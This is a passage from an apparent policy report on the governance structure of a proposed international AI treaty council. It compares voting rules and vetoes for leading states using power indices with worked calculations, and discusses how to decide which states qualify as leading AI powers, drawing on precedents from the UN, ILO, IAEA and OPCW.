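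A leading chamber is therefore probably better suited to a world with several AI powers of similar strength, none tied to a rival bloc, than to the present one. Intelsat's members could accept group rules in 1973 because most of them were allies, but the United States and China would want individual protection at least on the questions they consider most dangerous.

A regional chamber is easier to justify now, because two vetoes do not protect the other members from an agreement between Washington and Beijing. It adds the most protection if the leading group is large or likely to grow. On a council of 20 that decides by simple majority, two leading states acting together need the votes of nine of the other 18 members. With a separate regional chamber they need ten, only one more. If eight of the 20 were leading states, they would need three of the other 12 under a single count, but seven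 under a double majority.

It would also create another place for decisions to fail. A leading state could avoid the blame for a veto by persuading its friends in the regional chamber to block a proposal. Regional quarrels unrelated to AI could hold up a measure that both leaders support. Requiring only a simple majority in the regional chamber, not counting abstentions, would limit this risk. A two-thirds threshold would give the wider membership more protection, but would let just over a third of those members stop urgent action.

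One compromise would start with a leading chamber of two members, the United States and China, and require a majority of the chamber to support each decision. Each state would have a veto at first, but would lose it when a third state qualified, since two votes out of three would then be enough. Ending the vetoes would not require the kind of treaty amendment that has proved so difficult at the UN. However, both states would have a strong reason to keep a third out, so they could not be allowed to control admission.

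## How much power each rule gives: a worked comparison

If a leading chamber contains only the United States and China, one wording of the double majority lets either country block a decision, while another lets them block it only together. A *power index* can measure how much this difference matters by calculating how often a member's vote decides the outcome under each rule. Negotiators can calculate it before they know what the council will vote on.

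### Weight is not power

Suppose three members of a council have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a decision needs 51. The member with 49 votes has no more power than the member with one, even though it has almost as many votes as the largest member. Each of the two smaller members can win only with the largest member's support, because together they have 50 votes, one too few.

Luxembourg was worse off in the original council of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union. It had one vote, every other member had two or four, and a decision needed 12 votes. The others' votes always added up to an even number, so Luxembourg could never turn 11 votes into 12. Its voting power was zero, as Numbers and Shapes' *Voting power* explains.

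The mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik worried that designers of voting systems could create such biases without noticing. In *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954), they proposed an index based on the order in which members join a coalition. The *pivotal* member is the one whose votes first bring the total up to the threshold. If *n* members can join in any order, there are *n*! possible orders (*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1), and

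Shapley-Shubik power of a member = orders in which it is pivotal ÷ *n*!

Three members can join in six orders. The member with 50 votes is pivotal in four of them. Each of the others is pivotal in only one, where it joins second, after the member with 50 votes. Their shares of power are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

The Penrose-Banzhaf index goes through every possible combination of yes and no votes by the other members, regardless of order, and counts a *swing* whenever the remaining member's vote would decide the result.

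Penrose-Banzhaf power of a member = its swings ÷ 2^(*n* − 1)

The Penrose-Banzhaf measure is the probability that a member's vote decides the outcome if every other member votes by tossing a coin. In the example, the probabilities are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. Many authors rescale them to total 100%, which gives 60%, 20% and 20%.

Neither index shows whether the body can decide anything. The sociologist James Coleman proposed a separate measure for this, the power of a collectivity to act.

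Power to act = combinations of votes that pass a proposal ÷ 2^*n*

Coleman also distinguished two kinds of power. A member's *power to prevent action* is its number of swings divided by the number of combinations that pass a proposal, and its *power to initiate action* is the same number of swings divided by the number of combinations that fail. Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices*, argued that researchers had neglected this distinction because the two are equal under simple majority rule. They can differ greatly when the threshold is higher.

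### The Security Council by three indices

The UN Security Council is the standard test case. Most calculations treat every vote as a yes or a no, so a proposal needs yes votes from all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected ones. An elected member is then pivotal only if it joins ninth, after all five permanent members and three other elected ones. This gives it a Shapley-Shubik power of about 0.0019, compared with 0.196 for a permanent member.

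| Index | Each permanent member | Each elected member | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Shubik | 19.6% | 0.19% | 105 to 1 |
| Penrose-Banzhaf, rescaled | 16.7% | 1.65% | 10 to 1 |
| Deegan-Packel | 11.1% | 4.4% | 2.5 to 1 |

The Deegan-Packel index counts only winning coalitions that would lose if any member left, and divides the credit for each equally among its members. Abe (2026), in *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games*, warned that differences between indices let critics of a voting rule choose the one that makes power look most concentrated, while its defenders choose another.

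The indices can give opposite results on whether a reform helped elected members. In 1965 the council grew from 11 members to 15 by adding four elected seats, and the threshold rose from seven votes to nine. Each elected member's share of power fell from 0.22% to 0.19% on the Shapley-Shubik index, as Gonit Sora's *Is it me, or is "Veto" starting to sound really good* pointed out. *Designing Stable Elections* (2020) concluded that the reform gave elected members more power, because their share on the rescaled Penrose-Banzhaf index rose from 1.59% to 1.65%. The power of the council as a whole to act fell slightly, from 2.8% to 2.6% on Coleman's measure.

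The two indices give different results because they are based on different assumptions about what is at stake. The Shapley-Shubik index treats a vote as a contest for a prize that the winners share, while the Penrose-Banzhaf index measures influence over an outcome that is the same whoever brought it about. Coleman thought most collective decisions were of the second kind. An AI council's vote to inspect a data centre would also be of that kind, since members do not divide up an inspection. But a state with a veto could demand something in return for its consent, such as senior posts in the secretariat or looser export controls. The more such bargaining there is, the more relevant the Shapley-Shubik figures become.

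### A 15-member AI council

Consider a council of 15, including the United States and China, in which each member has one vote and a decision needs nine. The council could use any of three rules:

- equal votes, with no special rights for the two leaders;
- one leader must agree, so that the two can block a proposal only together;
- both leaders must agree, so that each has a veto.

We can calculate the two leaders' Shapley-Shubik power by looking only at where they come in the order of joining. There are 15 × 14 = 210 ways to place them.

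Under equal votes, whoever joins ninth is pivotal. Each leader is ninth in 14 of the 210 placements, or 6.7%, so the two together have 13.3% of the voting power.

If at least one leader must agree, the ninth member to join is still pivotal unless both leaders join later, in which case the first of them to join is pivotal. Each leader therefore gains the 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 placements in which it joins tenth or later and the other leader joins after it. This brings its total to 29 out of 210, or 13.8%. Together the leaders have 27.6%.

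If both leaders must agree, one is pivotal when it joins ninth or later and the other has already joined. This happens in 8 + 9 + 10 + 11 + 12 + 13 + 14 = 77 placements, or 36.7%, so their combined share is 73.3%.

The power to act is the share of the 2^15 = 32,768 possible combinations of votes that pass a proposal. Under equal votes, a proposal passes if at least nine members vote yes, which happens in 9,949 combinations (30.4%). Requiring at least one leader to agree excludes the 1,093 of these in which both leaders vote no, leaving 8,856 (27.0%). If both leaders must agree, a proposal also needs at least seven yes votes from the other 13 members. This happens in half of those members' 8,192 combinations, so 4,096 of the 32,768 (12.5%) pass.

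| Measure | Equal votes | One leader must agree | Both leaders must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Shubik power, both leaders together | 13.3% | 27.6% | 73.3% |
| Shapley-Shubik power, each other member | 6.7% | 5.6% | 2.1% |
| Penrose-Banzhaf power, each leader | 18.3% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Penrose-Banzhaf power, each other member | 18.3% | 15.3% | 5.6% |
| A leader's power to prevent action | 30.2% | 46.3% | 100% |
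| A leader's power to initiate action | 13.2% | 17.1% | 14.3% |
| Share of proposals that pass | 30.4% | 27.0% | 12.5% |

A leader's chance of deciding the outcome is 25% whether one leader must agree or both must, so a veto does not increase it. The veto lets each leader block any proposal, but it lowers each leader's power to initiate action from 17.1% to 14.3% because the other leader can block proposals too. The other 13 members lose the most, since their chance of deciding a vote falls by nearly two-thirds.

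In 1943, the United States expected to hold about a third of the votes at the future IMF and wanted major decisions to require four-fifths of them. John Maynard Keynes objected that this rule would limit American power to make changes as much as it increased American power to block them. Leech's calculations support him. At the 85% threshold the IMF now uses for special decisions, every large member has close to zero power by every measure, except that the United States has total power to prevent action.

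The Americans made their choice because they did not trust the new institutions. But a leading AI state that mainly needs the council to act may do better under the rule that requires only one leading state to agree.

### States that are seldom on the council

These figures overstate the other members' power, because they count only the states that have seats. If 193 states join the agreement, 191 of them share 13 seats, and a state without a seat has no vote. Gould and Rablen (2016), in *Equitable representation in councils*, accounted for this problem on the Security Council by multiplying a state's power by the share of time it can expect to serve. They estimated that share by simulating 100,000 years of elections, in which each country's chances depended on its population, its income and the time since it last served.

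The table applies some of their results to the AI council. It probably understates the chances slightly, since the Security Council has only ten elected seats. The last row shows the results if every state had an equal chance.

| State | Share of years on the council | Average power, equal votes | One leader must agree | Both leaders must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States or China | 100% | 6.7% | 13.8% | 36.7% |
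| India | 51.7% | 3.4% | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| Kenya | 9.4% | 0.63% | 0.53% | 0.19% |
| Chad | 1.0% | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.02% |
| Any other state, with equal chances | 6.8% | 0.45% | 0.38% | 0.14% |

For a state such as Chad, how the council fills its seats matters more than the veto. Chad would have twice as much power if every state had an equal chance of a seat and two states had vetoes (0.14%) as it would with equal votes and elections like the Security Council's (0.07%). A small country's negotiators might therefore do better to push for a rotating seat, like the alphabetical one in the test-ban treaty, than to oppose the leaders' veto. India has the opposite interest, because it would lose most of its influence under any of the rules if every state had an equal chance of a seat.

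### The square-root rule

None of this shows how much power a country should have. The best-known mathematical standard for this comes from Lionel Penrose, who in 1946 also devised the index that John Banzhaf rediscovered in 1965. Penrose wanted every person in the world to have the same chance of affecting the result.

Suppose each country holds a national vote and its delegate follows the result. One citizen's vote matters only if the rest of the country splits evenly. If everyone votes independently, the probability of this in a country of *N* voters is about √(2/(π*N*)), which is one in 1,250 for a million voters and one in 12,500 for 100 million. Each voter in the larger country has a tenth of the influence, so that country should have ten times the power to make up for it. A country's power should therefore be proportional to the square root of its population. Gould and Rablen showed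 that, on a council with changing members, this applies to a country's average power, including the years it spends without a seat.

The Security Council is far from this standard. By their estimates, Britain has more than 21 times its fair share of power and China about 3.8 times, while Dominica has 0.8% of its fair share. Africa as a region has around a third of its fair share, and Eastern Europe has just over twice its fair share.

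The AI council would also fall short. The United States has about six times Kenya's population, so under the rule it should have about 2.5 times Kenya's power. With the same election chances as before, and measured by the Penrose-Banzhaf index as the rule requires, its power would be 11 times Kenya's even under equal votes, because its seat is guaranteed. It would be 17 times Kenya's if one leader must agree, and 47 times if both must.

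The square-root rule depends heavily on the assumption that citizens of the same country vote independently. Gould and Rablen found that if they all wanted the same thing, fairness would instead require every country to have the same average power, whatever its population. Real opinion on AI will lie between these extremes. The rule also ignores what an agreement needs from its members. A research summary from AMSE, the Aix-Marseille School of Economics, treats fair weights as a reference point and explains why countries that might not respect an agreement get more than their fair weight. The square-root rule is similarly useful for measuring how much fairness an agreement has given up to bring in the leading states.

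### What the calculations leave out

Power indices treat each member's vote as a coin toss, and an obvious objection is that governments do not vote that way. Leech replied that the coin toss describes members' rights, since each is free to vote either way, and is not meant as a prediction. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, also said his analysis could not predict behaviour by itself. By the coin-toss calculation, the Security Council should pass only 2.6% of proposals, yet it adopts dozens of resolutions in most years, because members negotiate the text beforehand and drop most drafts that cannot pass. The figures of 30.4%, 27.0% and 12.5% should therefore be used only to compare rules, not to forecast results.

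A model with only yes and no votes cannot represent abstention, which the Security Council does not count as a veto when a permanent member abstains. If each member is equally likely to vote yes, vote no or abstain, a permanent member is about twice as powerful as an elected one, rather than ten times. The 15-member example assumes that a leader must vote yes for a proposal to pass. If abstaining did not block a proposal, two vetoes would reduce the other members' power less.

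There is also no neutral choice of index. When both leaders must agree, they together have 73.3% of the power by the Shapley-Shubik index, 40.5% by the rescaled Penrose-Banzhaf index and 22.2% by Deegan-Packel. Abe's solution is a single measure of concentration based on the Deegan-Packel index. By his formula, power is barely more concentrated in the council with two vetoes than in the one with equal votes (0.071 against 0.067), which anyone worried about deadlock will find hard to accept. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) notes an opposite problem at the IMF, where the Shapley-Shubik index tends to understate the largest member's real influence. Negotiators should calculate more than one index and be suspicious of any argument that works with only one.

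### When the leaders bring allies

For an AI council, the assumption that members vote independently matters most where allies follow a leader. Some indices allow for this. Godfrey computed one based on how close states' preferences are, and *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) divided the members of the IMF into groups. A simpler method is to treat each bloc as one member that casts all the bloc's votes.

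If each leader brings three allies, there are two blocs of four votes and seven unaligned members, or nine players in all. There are 9 × 8 = 72 ways to place the two blocs in the joining order. Under equal votes, a bloc is pivotal if between five and eight votes are in favour before it joins. This happens in 14 placements where the other bloc has already joined and six where it has not, so each bloc has 20/72, or 27.8%, of the voting power. The table also shows a less even case, in which the United States has five allies and China has two.

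| Votes in the American and Chinese blocs | Rule | American bloc | Chinese bloc | All unaligned members | Proposals that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (no allies) | Equal votes | 6.7% | 6.7% | 86.7% | 30.4% |
| 1 and 1 (no allies) | Both leaders must agree | 36.7% | 36.7% | 26.7% | 12.5% |
| 4 and 4 | Equal votes | 27.8% | 27.8% | 44.4% | 36.1% |
| 4 and 4 | Both leaders must agree | 48.6% | 48.6% | 2.8% | 24.8% |
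| 6 and 3 | Equal votes | 55.4% | 12.5% | 32.1% | 41.8% |
| 6 and 3 | Both leaders must agree | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 25.0% |

The table omits the rule that one leader must agree because it no longer makes a difference. With only six or seven unaligned members, no proposal can get nine votes without support from one of the blocs.

Allies can add about as much power as formal privileges. With three allies each, the two sides together have 55.6% of the power under equal votes, up from 13.3% without allies. Whether this power belongs to the leaders depends on how the blocs decide. If the leader dictates its bloc's vote, its allies have no power. If the four members of a bloc have equal votes and need three to support a proposal, each has an 18.6% chance of deciding the council's vote. A member that left the bloc and voted alone would have a 12.3% chance. An ally can therefore gain power by joining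 a bloc, but only if it has real influence over how the bloc votes.

The last column of the table is too optimistic because it assumes that each bloc votes at random, independently of the other. If the blocs always opposed each other, no proposal would pass when both leaders must agree. Under equal votes, the bloc with six votes would need only three of the six unaligned members and would win 65.6% of the time. The bloc with three would need all six and would win 1.6% of the time. China would then have strong reason to insist on a veto, much as the Soviet Union did in 1946, even though the written rules treated it exactly like the United States.

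The veto would restore the balance between the two leaders but reduce everyone else's power. With blocs of six and three, the leaders and their allies have exactly nine votes, so the six unaligned members become as powerless as Luxembourg was. A separate chamber for the 13 other members would not help them if it decided by simple majority, because seven of the 13 are allies of one leader or the other. Unaligned states would have a say only if the chamber required at least eight votes.

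## Deciding which states count as leading, and revising the list

A council cannot give leading AI states reserved seats or vetoes until its members agree on which states those are. Most governments today would name the United States and China. They would find it harder to agree on a third, or to tell either of those two that it no longer qualified.

### Names, criteria and formulas

The simplest method is to name the leading states in the treaty, as the UN Charter does. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar: the United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, and other states with power or "specific leverage over AI development" might join later. With a named list, nobody has to measure anything and no majority can vote a leader out, but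 the ranking stays as it was in the year governments signed.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines nuclear-weapon states by date rather than by name, counting only countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualified, and no state could gain the status by testing later. A cut-off date would stop governments from racing to qualify as leading AI states, but it could also keep out countries the agreement later needs. India, which first tested a nuclear device in 1974, has never joined that treaty.

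A treaty can also state a general criterion and let a council apply it each year, as the IAEA does. This keeps the list flexible, but a state's seat depends on a majority of the council. A formula removes that judgement, but governments first have to agree on its inputs and their weights. The IAEA's experts failed to agree on these in the 1990s.

### The ILO's chief industrial states

The International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets labour standards, has used a general criterion to identify its leading states for a century. Governments, employers and workers sit on its council, the Governing Body. When the ILO began in 1919, eight of the council's 12 government seats were for the members "of chief industrial importance", and the Council of the League of Nations settled disputes over which states those were.

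An organising committee drew up the first list, which included Switzerland and Belgium but not India. The committee had combined totals, such as the number of industrial workers, with ratios to population or area. The ratios counted against India, which was large and mostly rural. India, then under British rule but a member in its own right, argued that it had one of the world's largest industrial workforces. In 1922 the League's Council accepted the claim. India and Canada joined the list, and Switzerland and Denmark dropped out. Denmark had taken the place meant for the United States.

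AI negotiators would face the same choice between totals and ratios, and Switzerland would again do better under ratios. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Switzerland has the most AI researchers and developers per head, while India has the second-highest total, after the United States, among the countries covered.

The ILO's Governing Body now decides itself which ten states qualify as leading, but an impartial committee must first consider the question. A state that disagrees can appeal to the ILO's annual conference, and the disputed list applies in the meantime. The IAEA offers no such protection. The ILO's ten leading states are Brazil, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and they hold ten of the 28 government seats.

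In 1986 the conference adopted an amendment that would abolish these reserved seats, double the number of government seats to 56 and divide them among the regions. It needs acceptance by two-thirds of the ILO's members, including at least five of the ten chief industrial states, so six of the ten can keep the reserved seats by not accepting it. Of the ten, only India and Italy had accepted as of 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Instrument for the amendment of the Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* lists many acceptances from the first few years, including Argentina's and Belgium's, but none from Brazil or China.

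The 1986 amendment is still not in force forty years later. The Governing Body asked in 2025 and again in March 2026 for an event to promote its ratification, and ILO's *High-Level Event to promote the ratification of the 1986 Instrument of Amendment* announced one for that year's conference. The process for choosing the ten states was also on the agenda, according to ILO's *تقرير رئيس مجلس الادارة 2025 2026* (2026). The ILO has therefore been able to change which states hold the reserved seats, but not to remove the seats.

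### Computing power, by place and by owner

A general phrase such as "most advanced in AI" would leave the council to choose among several measures. The most obvious measure is computing capacity on a state's territory, since inspectors would have to visit it. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

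China's share of the world's AI computing capacity depends heavily on the unit used. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips, but many of them are weaker models. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, uses Epoch AI's data on chip ownership. It puts China at 11.5% of world capacity measured by electrical power, but only about 5% measured by computing power, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. Europe as a whole also has roughly 5%, so the choice of unit could determine whether China looks like a clear second or level with Europe.

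The Gulf states would gain most from a measure that counts the data centres on a state's territory. Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranked the United Arab Emirates (UAE) alongside the United States as the most competitive places to build data centres, largely because companies can get them running quickly. The UAE has announced sites with five gigawatts of capacity, about a sixth of the world's capacity at the start of 2026, but counting announced sites would overstate what it has now. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* credited the United States with 39.7 million H100-equivalents, and Mr Branding's *United States Anchors the Field* (2025) gives over 23 million for the UAE from the same ranking. Both figures exceed Stanford HAI's total of 17.1 million for the whole world at the end of 2025, so the ranking probably includes sites that nobody has built yet.

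Counting computing capacity by owner instead of by location would shift much of it to the United States. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But most developers of the strongest models do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated in November 2026 that capacity rented abroad provided about a fifth of China's computing power, and a third of what it could use to train its most advanced models. Neither method would credit this rented capacity to China, because a count by territory would credit it to the host country and a count by owner to the cloud company.

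### Models, chips and researchers

Counting models makes China look much closer to the United States. Of the notable models released in 2025, Stanford HAI attributed 50 to the United States, 30 to China and five to South Korea. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. This count gives minor and major models equal weight. Poleg found that the United States and China account for nearly everything when models are weighted by the computing power used to train them. According to ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, but that the best Chinese models lag by only 6.5 months.

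A list based on control of chip production looks very different. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes virtually every leading AI chip. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits, and its optics come from the German company Zeiss. Globaia lists Japan's Shin-Etsu as the sole supplier of a light-sensitive coating for chips. It also lists Japan's Tokyo Electron as one of four companies that control most other chip-making equipment; the other three are American. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron lead in the memory that AI chips need. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) notes that many steps in this supply chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, the items covered by nuclear export controls have between six and 59 manufacturers each.

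Export values are a poor measure of this kind of control. According to figures from the insurer Allianz Trade in The Asset, China has 18% of trade in AI-related goods, Taiwan 12%, Hong Kong 11% and Japan only 3%. Hong Kong's share is presumably mostly goods passing through. Anyone counting production steps also has to decide whether to credit each step to the state where it takes place or the state whose companies own it. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, linked Swiss companies to nine parts of the supply chain but found only one on Swiss territory. For Vietnam, they found four parts on its territory but linked its companies to one.

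For research talent, Stanford HAI counted about 220,500 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, 50,500 in India and 48,500 in Germany. The data leave out China, which would certainly be near the top. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), citing The Economist, names China and the United States as the leaders in top AI researchers.

| Measure | Leading states and territories |
|---|---|
| Number of data centres, 2025 | United States, Germany, United Kingdom, China, Canada, France, Australia, Netherlands, Russia, Japan |
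| Computing power on territory, apparently with planned sites, 2025 | United States, UAE, Saudi Arabia; then, in no order, China, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, United Kingdom |
| Notable models, 2025 | United States, China, South Korea; then Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom, with one each |
| Control of a step in chip production, not ranked | Germany, Japan, Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan, United States |
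| AI authors and inventors, 2025, without China | United States, India, Germany, United Kingdom, Canada, France, Australia, Netherlands, Italy, Brazil |

The second row uses TRG Datacenters' ranking, whose ten countries appear in Mreža's *Tko predvodi utrku u AI čipovima i infrastrukturi?*. The rows on data centres, models and researchers use Stanford HAI's figures. The table has no row for ownership because the published estimates are by company and group all Chinese buyers together.

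Only the United States is in every row. The Netherlands is a leader in chip equipment and ranks eighth for researchers, but had no notable model in 2025. South Korea ranks third for models but 16th for researchers, one place below Japan. The UAE and Saudi Arabia follow the United States in the second row, but are in the bottom two places among the 21 countries in the talent data. Germany ranks above China by number of data centres, because the count ignores the size of each centre.

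### Buying a seat

Like votes weighted by computing power, seats awarded for it would reward states for building more. Suppose a state gets a reserved seat once it has 5% of the world's AI computing power, and one government has 4%. With a world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents, it has 684,000 and needs 180,000 more:

(684,000 + 180,000) ÷ (17,100,000 + 180,000) = 5%

Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so the additional chips would cost roughly $5.6 billion, not counting buildings and electricity. A rich state could well think that a permanent voice in AI governance is worth that much.

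Keeping the seat would cost far more. World capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a state that stopped building would fall from 5% of the total to 1.5% within a year, and it would have to more than triple its capacity annually to stay above the threshold. Negotiators could limit the race to build by using figures from before the talks began. They could also count only capacity that inspectors have verified, up to whatever limit the agreement sets, so that building beyond the limit wouldn't help a state qualify.

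Secrecy also makes computing power hard to measure, especially China's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated about 2.8 million H100-equivalents by each of two independent methods, but expected the figure to be right only to within an order of magnitude. The Institute for Progress later estimated 4.6 million, though growth may explain part of the difference. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Official trade data do not resolve the uncertainty. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

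This uncertainty matters less for seats than for weighted votes. On all of these estimates, China probably has more computing power than any other single state except the United States, which is enough to justify a seat. But if votes were weighted by computing power, every dispute about smuggled chips would also affect how much power states had on the council.

Model counts are easier to manipulate. Epoch AI's database, which Stanford HAI uses, links a model to a country if even one author of the model's paper works at an institution there, so a government could pay for a place on foreign teams. Companies can also keep their strongest models secret. And a state would have a reason to encourage dangerous development to prove that it leads.

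Judging states by their research talent creates less harmful incentives, because training more scientists does not directly add to the danger. But the usual indicators of talent, such as patent counts, are easy to inflate. China received 74% of the AI patents granted in 2024 and the United States about 12%, yet American patents attract more than half of all citations to AI patents.

Control of chip production is relatively public and the hardest of the five tests to fake, since a rival to ASML or TSMC would take decades to build. However, it rewards states for preserving monopolies, and China would never accept it as the only test. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A test that states could pass with either large computing capacity or control of an essential production step would include China and the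 states whose factories an inspectorate needs to monitor. It would produce about seven leading members rather than two, which is a reason to give them seats but not vetoes.

### Taiwan

Taiwan, one of those seven, could not take its seat. Most treaty bodies have excluded it since 1971, when the UN General Assembly recognised the People's Republic as the only representative of China. Taiwan belongs to neither the IAEA nor the OPCW, but it joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", because the WTO admits territories that run their own trade policy.

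The IAEA nevertheless inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities. Taiwan had ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty before it lost its place in the agency, and a 1971 agreement between the IAEA, Taiwan and the United States kept inspections going. The agency calls the island "Taiwan, China", treats the relationship as non-governmental and publishes its findings each year. China has tolerated this arrangement since it joined the agency in 1984, so it can apparently accept technical inspections that do not imply statehood.

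An AI agreement could track chips leaving TSMC's factories by copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without having a vote. Scher and colleagues' plan depends on such tracking, so it would have an obvious gap without Taiwan. But Taiwan accepted nuclear inspections partly because it relied on American reactors and fuel. In AI, other countries rely on Taiwan, so it could reasonably ask for more. A seat on a technical committee, under a name like the one it uses at the WTO, may be the most China would allow.

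The treaty would also have to settle which member's total, if any, includes chips made in Taiwan. China claims the island, so a careless test of production "on a state's territory" could let China take credit for chips that American export controls are supposed to keep from it. World Trade Atlas explains that one standard trade dataset lists Taiwan's exports under "Other Asia, nes" (not elsewhere specified), a vague label that avoids a similar question. Negotiators could likewise leave Taiwan's production out of every member's total.

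### The European Union as one member

Together, the EU countries might have a strong claim to be third in the world across all the measures, though none does alone. The five EU states in Stanford HAI's top 15 for data centres have 1,461 between them, more than any country except the United States. Eight EU states together have about 120,000 AI authors and inventors, over twice as many as India. The EU is also home to ASML and Zeiss. It is much weaker in computing power and in models. Its only notable model in 2025 came from France.

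International bodies have treated the EU in several ways. At the WTO, it is a member alongside its 27 states and casts 27 votes if it votes on their behalf. It is one of seven members of ITER, the international project to build an experimental fusion reactor, through Euratom, its nuclear energy community. The EU is not a member of the IAEA or the OPCW.

A single reserved seat would give Europeans the standing of a leading AI state, but they would be wary of giving up separate seats for it. EU countries hold ten of the 35 seats on the IAEA Board for 2026–27. A single seat would also be awkward because of how the EU divides powers. The European Commission supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, but national security remains with the member states, so the Commission could not promise access to a French military laboratory.

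The EU could instead hold the reserved seat while its members keep their votes in the plenary and compete for ordinary council seats. The treaty would then have to prevent double counting, so that if Dutch chip equipment helps the EU qualify, the Netherlands cannot also use it to claim its own reserved seat. Other regions would probably also want a limit on how many ordinary seats EU members could hold.

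### How the Security Council grew without new permanent members

The UN had 51 members in 1945 and 113 by the end of 1963. Most of the new members were African and Asian states with little chance of a seat on the Security Council. In December 1963 the General Assembly voted by 97 to 11, with four abstentions, to add four elected seats to the Council. Of the five permanent members, only China, which Taiwan's government then represented, voted in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained.

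All five permanent members still ratified the amendment, which took effect in August 1965. Enlarging the council cut their share of the seats from 45% to 33%, but left their vetoes and the list of permanent members unchanged. Presumably none of them wanted to be blamed for shutting out dozens of new states whose support they were competing for.

The council has not grown since. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan have campaigned together for permanent seats, but regional rivals such as Argentina, Italy, Pakistan and South Korea oppose them. Candidates for a third or fourth leading seat in an AI agreement would meet the same resistance from neighbours, regardless of what the United States and China thought. It would help to agree on the criteria for new leading states before anyone knows which states will meet them.

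### Keeping the list up to date

Governments have tried three remedies for a list that no longer matches reality. They differ most in what happens when members cannot agree.

| Remedy | Example | Result if members cannot agree |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | UN Charter, after ten years | The old list continues |
| Automatic formula | Intelsat's investment shares | The shares change anyway |
| Expiring seat | Renewable seats on the League of Nations Council | The holder loses its seat |

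Scheduled reviews have the weakest record. The UN Charter required the General Assembly to consider in 1955 whether to hold a conference to review the Charter. The Assembly decided to hold one at "an appropriate time" but never has. The IMF reviews quotas at least every five years, but these reviews have been little more successful at shifting voting shares. A review gives members a chance to negotiate, but the states that benefit from the old list can wait for it to end without agreeing to changes.

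An automatic formula removes the advantage of waiting. It worked at Intelsat because governments could measure telephone traffic and had no reason to fake it. For AI, negotiators could make manipulation harder by averaging the data over several years and requiring a newcomer to pass the test at two successive counts. These rules would also stop states from gaining and losing seats because of small changes in the data. Someone would still need to update the formula as the technology changes, since a count of today's chips could mean little in ten years.

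If seats expire, a state must win renewal to keep its seat. In 1926 the League of Nations gave Germany a permanent seat on its Council, and Brazil, Poland and Spain demanded permanent seats too. The League offered them seats with three-year terms that the Assembly could renew. Poland accepted, but Brazil left the organisation, and Spain gave notice that it would leave but later changed its mind. A leading AI state might also leave, or threaten to, if offered a seat that others could refuse to renew.

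Expiry can also give the other members one strong chance to bargain. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required its parties to decide after 25 years whether to extend it. In 1995, states without nuclear weapons won new disarmament promises in return for making the treaty permanent, but this left them without another deadline they could use to enforce those promises. Repeated expiry would avoid this problem, but each time members would be uncertain whether the leaders would stay.

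A less threatening version would name the United States and China for a first term of perhaps ten years. After that, each would keep its seat only if it met the same published test as any other state. An independent panel would apply the test, with a right of appeal like the ILO's. The list could be in an annex that the organisation can change without national ratifications, which have held up the IAEA's amendment since 1999. Both countries would easily pass a test of computing power or models today, so they would give up little at the time of signing. China might still object to a panel that relied on American estimates of its capacity, and either country could refuse to let a veto depend on any test.

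## Which decisions the leaders control

A leading state's seat on a council gives it more power over some decisions than others. Acting alone, the United States or China could defeat a treaty amendment at the OPCW but could not stop an inspection. If a case moves to the UN Security Council, either can block sanctions.

| Decision about chemical weapons | How governments decide | Can the United States or China stop it alone? |
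|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection | Goes ahead unless 31 of 41 council members vote against it | No |
| Change to a technical annex | Passes if the council recommends it and no member objects; after an objection, needs two-thirds of those voting in the plenary | No, but either can force a vote |
| Amendment to the main treaty | Needs a majority of all members and no votes against | Yes |
| Suspension of a member's rights | Needs two-thirds of those voting in the plenary | No |
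| Sanctions that bind every state | Need nine of 15 votes in the Security Council and no permanent member against | Yes |
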